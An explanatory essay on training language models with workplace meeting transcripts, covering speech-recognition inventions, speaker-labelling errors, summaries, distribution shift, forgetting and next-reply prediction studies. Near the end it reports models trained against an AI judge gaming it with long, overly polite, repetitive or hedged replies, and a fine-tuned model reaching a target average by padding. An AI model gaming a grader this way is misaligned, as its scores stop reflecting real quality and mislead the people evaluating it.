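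In newer measurements, the rate of invented text varies widely with the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that several recent recognisers invented text in only about 0.01% of samples from English benchmark clips. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates for parliamentary speech but up to 20% for noisier telephone conversations. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent recognisers produced text 25% to 29% of the time when a file contained only noise. A developer can avoid some of this by cutting out stretches without speech before transcription, but that also removes the pauses.

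What speech recognisers invent may matter more for training than how often they do it. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the invention rates they found (21% to 44%, depending on the recogniser) are far above normal. The same few phrases kept coming up, including "okay", "yes", "yeah" and "thank you". On average, the ten phrases a recogniser invented most often made up 55% of its inventions. According to the review of earlier tests in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper also tends to write repeated acknowledgements when nobody is speaking.

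An extra "okay" does no harm in most conversations, but in Ben's silence it would look as if he had agreed to skip the security test. If recognisers make this error often, the transcripts used to train a model would show people giving in to their managers more often than they do. Nobody seems to have measured how often the error occurs in workplace meetings.

### Getting the speakers right

The usual measure for diarisation is the share of speaking time that the software gets wrong:

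DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speaking time.

A false alarm is speech that the software reports when there was none, and confusion is speech that it credits to the wrong person. Li, Tian and Watanabe (2026), in *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization*, tested a model that processes AMI meetings in 30-second pieces. It numbered the speakers afresh in each piece, so "speaker 1" could be Maya in one and Carla in the next, and the error rate was 66%. Matching the voices across pieces reduced it to 24%. After matching, the error rate was 12% where one person was speaking and 46% where several were speaking at once, mostly because the model missed some of the speech. Specialised systems do better, and the best one in the paper's comparison had an overall error rate of 11% on AMI.

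People often talk over each other in meetings. About 30% of the speech in the office recordings that Vispute and colleagues used was overlapping. Four of the five commercial services they tested returned transcripts that allowed only one speaker at a time, so a quiet objection made while someone louder was talking could easily be left out.

Suppose the software attributes Carla's second line to Ben. The mistake is easy to miss because "No, I'd rather tell them April" would be a natural answer to the question Maya had just asked him. In this version, Ben disagrees with Maya and gets his way, while Carla appears to want March to the end. The word error rate is still zero because every word is correct.

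A stricter measure, cpWER, catches the mistake. It joins all the words credited to each speaker, matches the software's speakers to the real ones in the way that gives the fewest errors, and then counts the word errors. Carla is missing six words and Ben has six too many, which makes 12 errors in 36 words, or 33%. The five commercial services scored between 34% and 55% on the office meetings.

Vispute and colleagues argue that a missing word only makes a record less complete, while a wrong speaker label can attribute a promise or a preference to someone who never expressed it. They haven't measured the resulting harm. The argument seems even stronger for training. "Security test" appears many times in a language model's other training text, so a stray "security text" will hardly affect the model. But if a wrong label hides that Carla changed her mind, nothing else in the training data could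 reveal it. Some wrong words, such as "impossible" for "possible", are just as damaging, but most aren't. Nearly any wrong label on a stated preference, however, attributes it to the wrong person.

Random errors in speaker labels would mostly blur the patterns in a large collection of transcripts, but errors that cluster could distort them. Diarisation, the step that labels who is speaking, is least accurate where people talk over each other. They probably do that more when they disagree, so the passages from which a model would learn most about conflict may have the least reliable labels.

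### From transcript to prediction examples

One remedy is to have people correct the transcripts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *M3FinMeeting* for 600 financial meetings they had transcribed with Whisper. The 100 English meetings averaged 0.96 hours and 10,086 tokens, or about 10,500 tokens an hour. Hand correction is practical for a benchmark of that size but would be very expensive for a collection as large as Defined.ai's.

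Developers may also delete filler, which is cheaper because a model can do it. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) is mainly a study of how to mix different kinds of meeting, but it also used a language model to remove lines that contained only greetings, false starts or brief responses such as "mm-hm". This cut about 15% of the tokens from the conversational collections, and models trained on the shorter transcripts wrote summaries that were just as good. Brief responses seldom matter in a summary, but they might matter a great deal for a model that is supposed to learn how people show reluctance, and the experiment didn't test that. If Ben had answered Maya with a flat "right", the filter might well have deleted it.

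The developer then cuts the transcript to fit the model. Meta did much of Llama 3's pretraining on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens, which is less than an hour of talk. If the cut falls between Carla's two lines, the second piece shows that she prefers April but not that she had wanted March. Longer sequences avoid this, and many current models can take in several hours of meetings at once.

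Dividing up the audio for speech recognition involves a similar choice. One of the systems that Lee and colleagues tested had a cpWER of 36% on AMI's headset recordings when it processed 30-second pieces, and 24% with pieces of five and a half minutes. Processing a whole meeting at once was riskier because the system occasionally got stuck repeating a phrase, which ruined the entire transcript. This happened in one of the 16 headset recordings.

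Finally, the developer writes out the speakers' names or labels along with their words. Around this stage, the developer also replaces names to protect people. The labels are part of the text, so the model has to predict who will speak next as well as what they will say.

The diarisation error changes the loss. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 5% after Carla's label, since she has just argued for March, but 40% after Ben's. The loss on that word is about 3.0 in the correct transcript and 0.9 in the faulty one. Training changes a model more where its prediction was worse, so the correct transcript would raise the probability it gives to a salesperson changing sides, while the faulty one would mostly reinforce its existing predictions about engineers.

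This applies when the model has to predict the whole transcript, as in pretraining or midtraining. When Sood and colleagues fine-tuned models to write summaries, they calculated the loss only on the summary's words. A model trained like this learns what belongs in the minutes, but it isn't directly trained to predict what Carla will do.

### Training on the summary instead

Notetakers also produce summaries, which a developer might prefer to train on because they are short, tidy and easier to strip of personal details. The English summaries in M3FinMeeting average 927 tokens, about one for every 11 in the transcript. At that ratio, the six lines about the launch would shrink to roughly three words, perhaps "Launch now April".

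A more generous AI summary might read, "The team agreed to launch in April so that Ben could finish the security test." This is accurate, and it would help an assistant that needs the launch date. But it leaves out Maya's pressure, Ben's silence and Carla's change of mind, and "agreed" makes the decision sound easier than it was. Thousands of such sentences would teach a model what teams decide without showing how they reached those decisions.

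One advantage of summaries is that they can explain what the speakers took for granted. In *OSynth*, a collection of artificial meetings by Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), a manager opens a conversation with "Hey. Failover." The matching summary names the project and explains what is holding it up, so an outsider would learn more facts from it. But summaries can also lose what a speaker implied. When the manager asks when a colleague will have something to review, an engineer answers that another client is "pulling on him", which hints at an excuse. The summary replaces this with a neutral discussion of his "split availability".

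OSynth's summaries were written with access to the true facts of each meeting, which an ordinary notetaker doesn't have. If a notetaker's summaries were used for training, the errors that Khairy and colleagues found in meeting assistants, such as overconfident paraphrase, would enter the training data. Khairy and colleagues also built their own automatic grader, partly because standard ones failed to notice when answers left out dissenting views. A developer who filtered summaries with a standard grader could therefore keep ones that make meetings look more harmonious than they were.

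### What the speakers already know

Carla may have changed her mind because the last launch without a security test went badly, or because Ben rarely objects. Everyone in the room would know the reason, but it wouldn't appear in the transcript. People in meetings constantly refer to earlier meetings, documents and relationships without explaining them.

In October 2026, Porada and colleagues at Otter published OSynth, a collection they built to test how well models handle this. A language model generated 160 organisations, each with staff, projects and a calendar, then wrote their emails, slides and scripts for 2,126 meetings. Speech software turned the scripts into 570 hours of audio. Because the researchers know all the facts about each organisation, they can check a model's answers exactly.

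They tested OpenAI models and Google's Gemini models on 238 of the meetings, with three amounts of background information. In the first condition, the models had only the audio of one meeting. In the second, the models also had their own transcripts and notes from earlier meetings. The third added emails, slides, lists of names and samples of each person's voice.

| | One meeting | With own notes on earlier meetings | With documents, names and voices |
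|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks assigned to the right person | 49% | 50% | 69% |
| Gemini: tasks assigned to the right person | 7% | 7% | 63% |
| OpenAI: same person given the same name across meetings | 22% | 22% | 48% |
| Gemini: same person given the same name across meetings | 27% | 25% | 35% |

The researchers gave partial credit for the OpenAI models' task assignments but not for Gemini's, so those two rows aren't comparable. Within each row, notes on earlier meetings made almost no difference, perhaps partly because those notes contained the models' own mistakes. For example, the OpenAI system assigned one task to "Bevan", an invented name. With its earlier notes, it changed this to "Devin", also invented. It found the right person, Devon Ashby, only with the documents and voices.

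Keeping track of people is difficult with real voices too. Twelve people took part in the 129 office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used. The best commercial systems identified 14 to 16 speakers, but another identified 75. A model trained on that system's transcripts could hardly learn that Carla usually puts the client first, because she would appear to be a different person every few meetings.

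OSynth is only a rough stand-in for a real company. Its emails and slides contain no typing errors and always fit the facts, so they probably help more than a real archive would. The voices can sound as if they are reading aloud. Human raters could tell OSynth's transcripts from real ones only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they saw excerpts of 150 to 300 words, which are too short to judge whether a series of meetings is coherent. In a test on eight real AMI meetings, adding the meeting's title and notes on earlier meetings raised Gemini's score for faithful summaries from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5.

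The test also supplied the background through retrieval rather than training models on it. Still, it suggests that an archive with the emails and documents around the meetings, like those that failed startups sell, would be more useful to a developer than a notetaker's transcripts alone. A developer without those documents could have a model add plausible background to each transcript, but its explanation of why Carla changed her mind would be a guess.

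## How meeting talk differs from web text

Even perfect meeting transcripts would teach a model little if people in meetings talked much as they do in the web text it has already learned from, such as podcast transcripts and forum posts. The case for buying meeting transcripts therefore assumes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model has been trained on and the data it is later used or trained on.

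### Measuring the difference

One way to measure the shift is to check how well a model predicts the new text. Suppose that in meetings the next word is x with probability p(x), while the model gives it the probability q(x). The model's average loss is the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x),

and its perplexity is exp(H(p, q)). A model with a perplexity of 6 does as badly as if it were guessing among six equally likely words, so lower is better.

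Ben's answer about the March launch gives a small example. Imagine that only "but", "that" or a full stop can follow "it's possible", with these invented probabilities:

| | "but" | "that" | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Web text | 10% | 60% | 30% |

A model that has learned the web's probabilities perfectly has a cross-entropy of 1.79 on meetings, or a perplexity of 6.0. A model that knew the meetings' own probabilities would still have a perplexity of 2.5, because nobody can be sure what Ben will say next. Only the gap between 2.5 and 6.0 comes from the shift. In symbols,

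H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the unpredictability of the talk itself and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost of using the wrong probabilities. Here each is about 0.90.

High perplexity on meeting transcripts is weak evidence that a model can learn much from them, because interruptions and transcription errors are hard for any model to predict. A fall in perplexity after training is better evidence, but the model might only have learned how often people use filler words such as "um".

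### Form, content and social situation

Meeting talk differs from web text most visibly in form. People speak in fragments, restart their sentences and talk over each other. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) studied the Switchboard corpus of phone calls, in which American strangers discussed an assigned topic. The callers averaged 14 words a turn and said "uh-huh" about once every 100 words.

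Public meetings are a poor guide to how people talk in private workplace meetings. In the excerpts collected for *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), turns averaged 8 tokens in AMI's design meetings and 10 in ICSI's research meetings, but 66 in parliamentary committees. The researchers had removed filler from the AMI and ICSI transcripts, which probably exaggerates the gap, but committee members clearly speak for much longer at a time.

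Meeting talk also differs in content because it includes plans that companies reject, most of which never become public. A company's website might announce the April launch but, like a summary of the meeting, leave out the abandoned March date.

The social situation is harder to see in the text. People in a meeting know who is listening and may face consequences for what they say. They also rely on shared history that transcripts leave out, and they develop shorthand with regular partners. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models formed such conventions, but mixed pairs did not.

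A developer could teach a model the form of meetings with almost any recorded conversation, so expensive private archives would be worth their price only for their content and the social situations they record.

### Conversation that models have already read

In tests at Tufts University, a language model was much worse than people at finding the points in a conversation where a listener could start speaking. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job* (2024) attributes this to training data that lacks any significant amount of transcribed conversation. *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I* (Wei, Li and Ding, 2025) similarly argues that models sound too formal because they learn mainly from books, articles and research papers, but it doesn't measure how much speech the training data contains. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading developers don't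 publish their training data.

The Pile, which EleutherAI did publish, contained plenty of conversation. Besides the Enron emails, it had film subtitles, captions from YouTube videos, European Parliament proceedings and chat logs from a technical support channel. Models have also had access to interviews, court hearings and podcast transcripts on the open web. Each resembles a private meeting in some respects:

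| Public source | What it shares with private meetings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and podcasts | Spontaneous speech | A joint decision, a private audience |
| Hearings and council meetings | Real decisions, differences in rank | Short turns, tentative proposals |
| Forums | Disagreement, half-formed ideas | Speech, colleagues, often real names |
| Leaked emails | Private audience, rank, real stakes | Interruptions, immediate replies |
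| Switchboard calls | Spontaneous speech between two people | Shared history, anything to lose |
| Federal Reserve transcripts from before October 1993 | Rank, shared history, real stakes, candour | Variety, since they cover one committee |

The premise is therefore wrong about conversation in general but more plausible about private deliberation. The web has examples of every feature in the table, but rarely all of them together.

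### How model-written dialogue differs from the real thing

If models have learned from web text how people talk to each other, they should be able to write realistic dialogue. *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tested this with messages from ten Americans aged 18 to 25. Each participant chatted with two partners for about 21 days, sending each at least 50 messages a day. It compared these ten conversations, which averaged about 17,000 tokens, with conversations of similar length written by language models playing invented characters.

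Software labelled the emotion and sentiment of each message. The researchers then measured each speaker's variety by entropy,

−Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the speaker's messages with label x. For example, someone whose messages were equally often positive, negative and neutral would score 1.58 bits, while someone who was positive 90% of the time and split the rest evenly would score 0.57. The real people expressed a wider range of emotions than the models' characters and differed more from one another. The models also showed too much empathy, even when the subject was unpleasant. *REALTALK* involved friendly texting, not work, and the researchers used another language model to score empathy. Still, *PRISM-X* (2026) found a similar lack of variety when models played the users of a chatbot. They differed from real users on all six of the behaviours it measured.

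Scantamburlo, Mezzanzana and colleagues (2026), in *SEMANTIC DELTA*, looked at topics instead. They used a program called Empath, which counts words associated with more than 200 themes and gives each theme a score. Their measure is

Δ = score of the strongest theme − score of the second strongest.

A conversation that scored 0.10 for work and 0.04 for money would have a Δ of 0.06. Conversations written by three small OpenAI models had a mean Δ more than twice that of the human texts, so they were more focused on one theme. The difference was statistically significant but small in absolute terms.

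The study's human texts were scripts from the television series *Friends*, the works of Shakespeare and Reddit threads about ChatGPT. Professional writers invented most of this dialogue, so it provides little evidence about spontaneous speech. In some prompts, the researchers also told the models to discuss a particular subject, which could by itself produce a tighter focus. A comparison with real meetings might give a different result, since an agenda also keeps people on one topic.

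Mayor and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving models much the same instructions the Switchboard callers had received. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged between 53 and 84 words a turn, while the callers averaged 14. In one set of conversations, GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely". When the researchers told Claude to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to sound natural, it began 77% of its turns with "oh".

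None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed since. They also don't show whether the models wrote unrealistic dialogue because their training data contained too little real dialogue.

### Missing data or assistant training

After pretraining, developers train most chatbots to be helpful and polite. This could explain the excessive empathy and the "absolutely" even if the training data had plenty of conversation. The cleanest test would compare dialogue the same model wrote before and after this training. None of the studies above did this, but Kamoi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence.

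Researchers gave models 30 turns from a real meeting or debate, with a summary of what came before, and asked for the next 30. Another model rated how collaborative each continuation was, from 1 to 10. The real continuations scored 5.7 on average. GPT-4.1 scored 8.6 when it wrote one turn at a time and 9.7 when it wrote all 30 at once, while Claude Opus 4 scored 9.9. The researchers then listed ten kinds of human imperfection, such as interruptions and evasive answers, and told the models to include them about as often as they appeared in the preceding conversation. With these instructions, GPT-4.1's score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time.

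GPT-4.1 could produce far too much uncooperative talk when asked, so it had evidently learned what such talk looks like. Its usual agreeableness therefore looks more like a result of assistant training than a gap in what it had learned. But it couldn't match how often real people interrupt or dodge a question, and training on real meetings might correct that.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 excerpts from human conversations, after which its average score matched the human average of 5.7. Such a large change from so little data again suggests that the model had already learned much of what it needed. However, it reached the human average by repeating itself and padding, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. In one example, the speakers did little except agree with each other.

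Mayor and colleagues found another sign that later training matters. The two open models they used, Vicuna and Wayfarer, averaged 17 and 19 words a turn, close to the human figure. Both are versions of Meta's Llama models, which also learned mostly from written text, but Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on chat conversations and Wayfarer's on adversarial role-play. The comparison with GPT-4 and Claude is imperfect because Vicuna and Wayfarer generated each conversation all at once, while GPT-4 and Claude generated theirs turn by turn.

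*REALTALK* suggests that fine-tuning on a small amount of conversation can teach a model a person's manner without making it better at predicting what they will say. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one of a person's two conversations and asked it to write that person's messages in the other. The model correctly matched whether the person asked a follow-up question or clarified something in 62% of messages, up from 40% before fine-tuning, but its overlap with the person's wording stayed at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

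Developers have huge numbers of chatbot conversations, but these can't supply everything that web text lacks. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) points out that people talking to each other interrupt and murmur "uh-huh", whereas a chatbot waits for the user to finish.

### Changing the training mixture

*MultiTalk* (2026) tested whether training on more group conversation would help. The researchers started with Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that can listen and talk at the same time. They trained it on 57,600 hours of artificial speech in English and Chinese, made from scripts written by a language model. The last stage of training used 3,200 hours of conversations among several people. They then gave the model the role of one participant in real recordings, including AMI and ICSI meetings, and had another model grade its contributions.

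| | Parameters | Multi-party skill, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi before training | 7 billion | 2.41 |
| Moshi after training | 7 billion | 8.56 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30 billion | 2.81 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9 billion | 9.00 |
| The real participants | – | 64.18 |

The researchers conclude that training data limits this skill more than model size does. The change in Moshi supports the claim about data, because its architecture stayed the same. The comparison with Qwen3-Omni is weaker evidence about size, since the two models differ in many other ways. MiniCPM-o, which was not trained on any of this data, also did slightly better than the trained Moshi.

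Moshi's score for keeping track of speakers rose from 5.4 to 14.6, but its score for handling disagreement rose only from 0 to 1.0. People scored 40.6 on disagreement. Perhaps scripts written by an agreeable language model contain little convincing disagreement. Real meetings might raise the disagreement score more, but the experiment didn't use any for training. It does show that a developer can teach a model some of the form of group conversation without buying private recordings.

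Variety mattered as well as quantity. When the last stage used 800 hours of group conversation, a random selection gave an overall score of 10.4, while conversations with exactly three speakers gave 8.3. An archive of mostly one kind of meeting may have a similar weakness.

Sood and colleagues, who ran the filler-removal test described earlier, studied the mixture using real transcripts from five collections: AMI, ICSI, the technical project meetings of the ELITR corpus, European Parliament debates and American city council meetings. The parliament and the councils supplied about 95% of the tokens. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write minutes, using the collections either in proportion to their size or in equal shares. They kept the total number of tokens the same, so any difference had to come from the mixture.

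They scored the minutes from 0 to 1 with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with minutes written by people. With 32 million tokens, equal shares raised the score on all three small collections: from 0.28 to 0.45 on ICSI, from 0.20 to 0.37 on ELITR and by 0.10 on AMI. The ICSI figures come from only six test meetings. The score for city councils fell from 0.69 to 0.65, and the parliament's barely changed.

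Adding more data in the old proportions took many more tokens to get the same benefit. The proportional mixture of 32 million tokens included 436,000 from ICSI, only slightly more than the 397,000 in an equal mixture of 2 million. The public proceedings also helped with workplace meetings, since a model fine-tuned on ICSI alone scored only 0.21, well below the balanced mixture. For minutes, at least, a modest number of workplace transcripts may help considerably if the developer combines them with public ones and gives them enough weight.

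### How new training makes a model forget

Giving meetings more weight can make a model worse at predicting web text. In the example of Ben's next word, suppose a developer trains the web model only on meetings until it has learned their probabilities. Its perplexity on meetings falls from 6.0 to 2.5, but its perplexity on web text rises from 2.5 to 6.0. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, because training on the new material overwrites what the model learned before.

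*DACIP-RC* (Khasanova, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the business phone company Dialpad. A Mistral model scored 35.5 out of 100 at sorting calls by purpose and outcome, while a version fine-tuned only to answer requests for meeting summaries scored 0.

The usual remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes some of the old data into the new. If a fraction r of the training text is old, the model minimises

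L = (1 − r) L_new + r L_old,

where L_new and L_old are its average losses on the two kinds of text. With equal amounts of each, a model that couldn't tell meetings from web text would learn the average of their probabilities, and its perplexity in the example would be 3.0 on both. Real models can do better because speaker labels and other clues reveal which kind of text they are reading. A model that always recognised a meeting could reach 2.5 on both.

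Replaying even a small share of old data reduces forgetting, according to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) says that too much leaves the model less able to learn the new material. Replay can also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments in which replay made new data up to 2.06 times as efficient in midtraining, but finds that replay can't fully replace seeing the new kind of data during pretraining.

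Dialpad used replay in what may be the closest published experiment to training on private meetings. In *DACP*, Fu, Khasanova and colleagues (2025) took 25 million transcripts of real business conversations, with personal details removed. The transcripts totaled about 25 billion tokens and averaged about 1,000 each, or roughly six minutes of talk, so most were probably phone calls, not long meetings. The researchers mixed them with an equal amount of educational web text and continued pretraining a Meta Llama model and a Mistral model on the mixture. They then fine-tuned these models, and versions without the extra pretraining, on the same tasks.

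On QMSum's meetings, which Dialpad hadn't used for training, the extra pretraining raised the Llama model's score on a version of ROUGE from 18.4 to 23.6 out of 100, and the Mistral model's from 8.8 to 23.4. The gains were only 0.5 and 3.4 points on Dialpad's own test of listing the tasks agreed in a call. The experiment had no control model trained further on only the extra web text, so some of the improvement may not have come from the conversations. It also tested only summaries and task lists, which are weak evidence of whether a model understands a speaker's intentions.

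Dialpad's other study casts doubt on how much a model gains from predicting transcripts word by word. Khasanova and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers about the company's transcripts. They trained one Llama model to predict only the answers and another to predict everything, including the conversation. The answer-only model averaged about 28 on Dialpad's tasks. The other averaged 18.5, barely above the 18.1 of an ordinary Llama assistant without this training. The best model trained only on answers also did slightly better than the ordinary assistant on two medical benchmarks, so there was no sign that it had lost medical knowledge.

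### Small models trained on speech

Researchers can separate the effect of transcribed speech from that of web text by training small models from scratch. Much of this work comes from BabyLM, a research competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. Participants often use transcripts of adults talking to children, which contain short sentences, repetition and immediate replies.

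Earlier work on a small model called BabyBERTa suggested that child-directed speech was unusually good for learning grammar. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia in English, French and German and found that models trained on Wikipedia usually did better. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) also found that child-directed speech had no unique value as training data. Being transcribed from speech therefore does not by itself make text better for training.

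These experiments apply only in part to meetings. They are well controlled because researchers can give two identical models the same number of words and change only the source. But they mostly test grammar and word meaning, and parents' speech to toddlers rarely involves negotiating budgets or deferring to a boss. A small model may also fail to learn about intentions from any source, in which case a comparison would wrongly suggest that meetings are useless. And because the small model starts with no training on web text, it can't show what a billion words of meetings would add to a model already trained on trillions of words.

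## Whether real conversation helps models predict people

The most direct argument for training on meetings is that a model can't predict people well without understanding them. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) write in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* that "to predict what someone will say is to model how they think." If they are right, a developer could teach a model about people's beliefs and aims just by training it to predict transcripts, without labelling those beliefs and aims.

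In symbols, let x be the conversation so far, y the next remark and s what the speaker believes and wants. Then

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) p(y | x, s),

where the sum runs over the states of mind that the speaker might be in. When Maya asks Ben, "So we skip the test?", a model could estimate how likely he is to think that skipping it is dangerous, and then how someone who thinks so would answer a manager. A model that did both well would have a working theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend.

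But training only checks p(y | x), the left-hand side of the equation, so a model can also learn it from habits of speech without estimating s. *MPCEval* (2026), a set of measures for group conversation, uses two clues to who will speak next: who was just named and who spoke recently. Neither clue requires knowing what the people in the room want.

Next-token training also gives a model little reward for understanding. Suppose that salespeople who have argued for a date stick to it 95% of the time. On the word that reveals Carla's choice, a model that predicts from this rate alone has an average loss of 0.20, and one that always predicted when a salesperson would change sides would have a loss of zero. Averaged over the 36 words in the exchange, the difference is less than 0.006 per word. A large model may still learn to make such predictions, because small reductions in loss add up over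 billions of words, but the improvement would barely show in its average loss.

Even people who follow a meeting closely can't predict all of it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), people watched recorded meetings and guessed who would speak next. They agreed with one another less about the next speaker than about whom the current speaker was addressing.

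### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child being tested has to say what that person thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews tests by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, in which GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-olds. He used 40 newly written tasks so that the model couldn't have memorised them. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tasks, such as making the bag transparent. The person could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if they expected chocolate, apparently because it had learned how these stories usually go.

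GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones do far better. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on ParaToMi, a test made of reworded false-belief stories. There is also some evidence about how much of this ability comes from text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models, and larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows, according to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). But language statistics didn't fully explain the same sensitivity in people.

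A high score also doesn't show that the model acts on what it has worked out. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a distinction between literal theory of mind, which means predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, and functional theory of mind, which means adapting to the person the model is dealing with. Critics argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. A model could answer correctly that Ben thinks the security test matters and still draft Maya a plan for skipping it.

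Transcripts are harder than short stories because people don't state their beliefs. *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) asked people and six models to rate how plausible different interpretations were of scenes from *Friends* that contained sarcasm or irony. The best model, GPT-4o, had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human ratings. All six models are now old, and people rated most interpretations as plausible, which left little variation to match. Scriptwriters also make irony clear to an audience, which people in a workplace meeting don't have to do for outsiders.

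### Training a model to predict the next reply

Gandhi and colleagues directly tested whether training on conversation makes a model better at predicting it. They used DailyDialog, a public collection of about 13,000 short two-person conversations about everyday subjects such as work, school and leisure. People wrote these conversations, many as practice material for English learners, so the dialogues lack the interruptions and private history of a meeting. The researchers split each conversation at every turn, which gave about 76,000 training examples. In each example, the model had to predict the next reply from the conversation so far. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

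The researchers varied two things, which gave four training conditions. The training signal was either the probability of the real reply or a score from a judge, and the model either replied at once or wrote out its reasoning first. The judge, another copy of the same small model, compared each generated reply with the real one and scored it for similarity of meaning and for how much of the real reply's information it included.

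Without reasoning, raising the probability of the real reply is ordinary fine-tuning. With reasoning it is harder, because the probability of the reply y depends on which thoughts z the model happens to write:

log p(y | x) = log Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

Here p(z | x) is the chance that the model writes the thoughts z after the conversation x, and p(y | x, z) is the chance that it then gives the real reply. There are far too many possible thoughts to add up. The researchers therefore maximised a lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed the one they cared about:

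L = Σ_z p(z | x) log p(y | x, z) ≤ log p(y | x).

The inequality holds because the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average. Suppose the model is equally likely to have either of two thoughts, one giving the real reply a probability of 40% and the other 10%. The reply's overall probability is 25%, which has a logarithm of −1.39, while the bound is the average of the two logarithms, −1.61. Unlike the full sum, the bound is easy to estimate by sampling a few thoughts and averaging their log probabilities for the reply.

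Training moves the weights in the direction

∇L = E[∇ log p(y | x, z)] + E[(log p(y | x, z) − b) ∇ log p(z | x)],

where ∇ means the change in weights that would raise a quantity fastest and E is the average over sampled thoughts. The term on the left makes the real reply more likely after a given thought. The term on the right makes a thought more likely if it helped more than usual, where "usual" is b, the average over 16 samples. In the example, b is −1.61, so the helpful thought scores +0.69 and the other −0.69. Nothing in the formula requires the thoughts to be about beliefs or aims. "People often answer a question with a question" would earn the same reward as an insight into the speaker if it helped as much.

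The researchers measured the log-probability each model gave to real replies it hadn't seen. Two people also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. A win rate of 50% would mean they chose the model's replies as often as the real ones. The perplexities below assume that the log-probabilities are averages per token.

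| Training | Mean log-probability | Perplexity | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | about 27,000 | 0% |

Training on real replies clearly helped the model predict them, and reasoning helped further. The difference in win rate between the two models trained on real replies could easily be due to chance with 100 samples. The better log-probability is firmer evidence that reasoning helped, but most of that improvement came in the first 100 training steps, which suggests the model was mainly learning the general style of these conversations.

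The paper's examples hint that training with reasoning may help a model respond in keeping with the speaker's role. In one, a mother talks to her sick child. The model trained with reasoning offers to call the doctor and stay at home, while the one trained without it suggests that the child go to the doctor, as if alone. But two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

The models trained with the judge learned to get high scores by writing long, overly polite replies, repeating what the other person had just said, or putting several possible answers in brackets. Reasoning made this worse because it helped them find replies that the judge scored highly. The researchers had also considered rewarding replies for having the right intention, which is what a developer would most want from meeting data. They dropped the idea because even the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest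 judge they tried, had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings of intention.

This failure doesn't rule out judges altogether. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model when a judge found its reply hard to distinguish from the real user's. A judge then rated that model as more human-like than models trained by fine-tuning, on similarity scores or on log-probability. This test favoured the model because it resembled the model's training. The researchers also recruited 360 people to pick out the real replies, but they left the log-probability model out of that comparison. A developer who wants to know whether training on meetings helps a model predict people would still do better to measure the likelihood it assigns to what people really said, because a model can't raise that score through flattery.

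Gandhi and colleagues started from a chatbot, so some of their gain may come from undoing its assistant training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that models fresh from pretraining already estimate the range of things people might say, and that assistant training narrows that range. Repeating the experiment with a model that had no assistant training would show how much the conversations themselves add.

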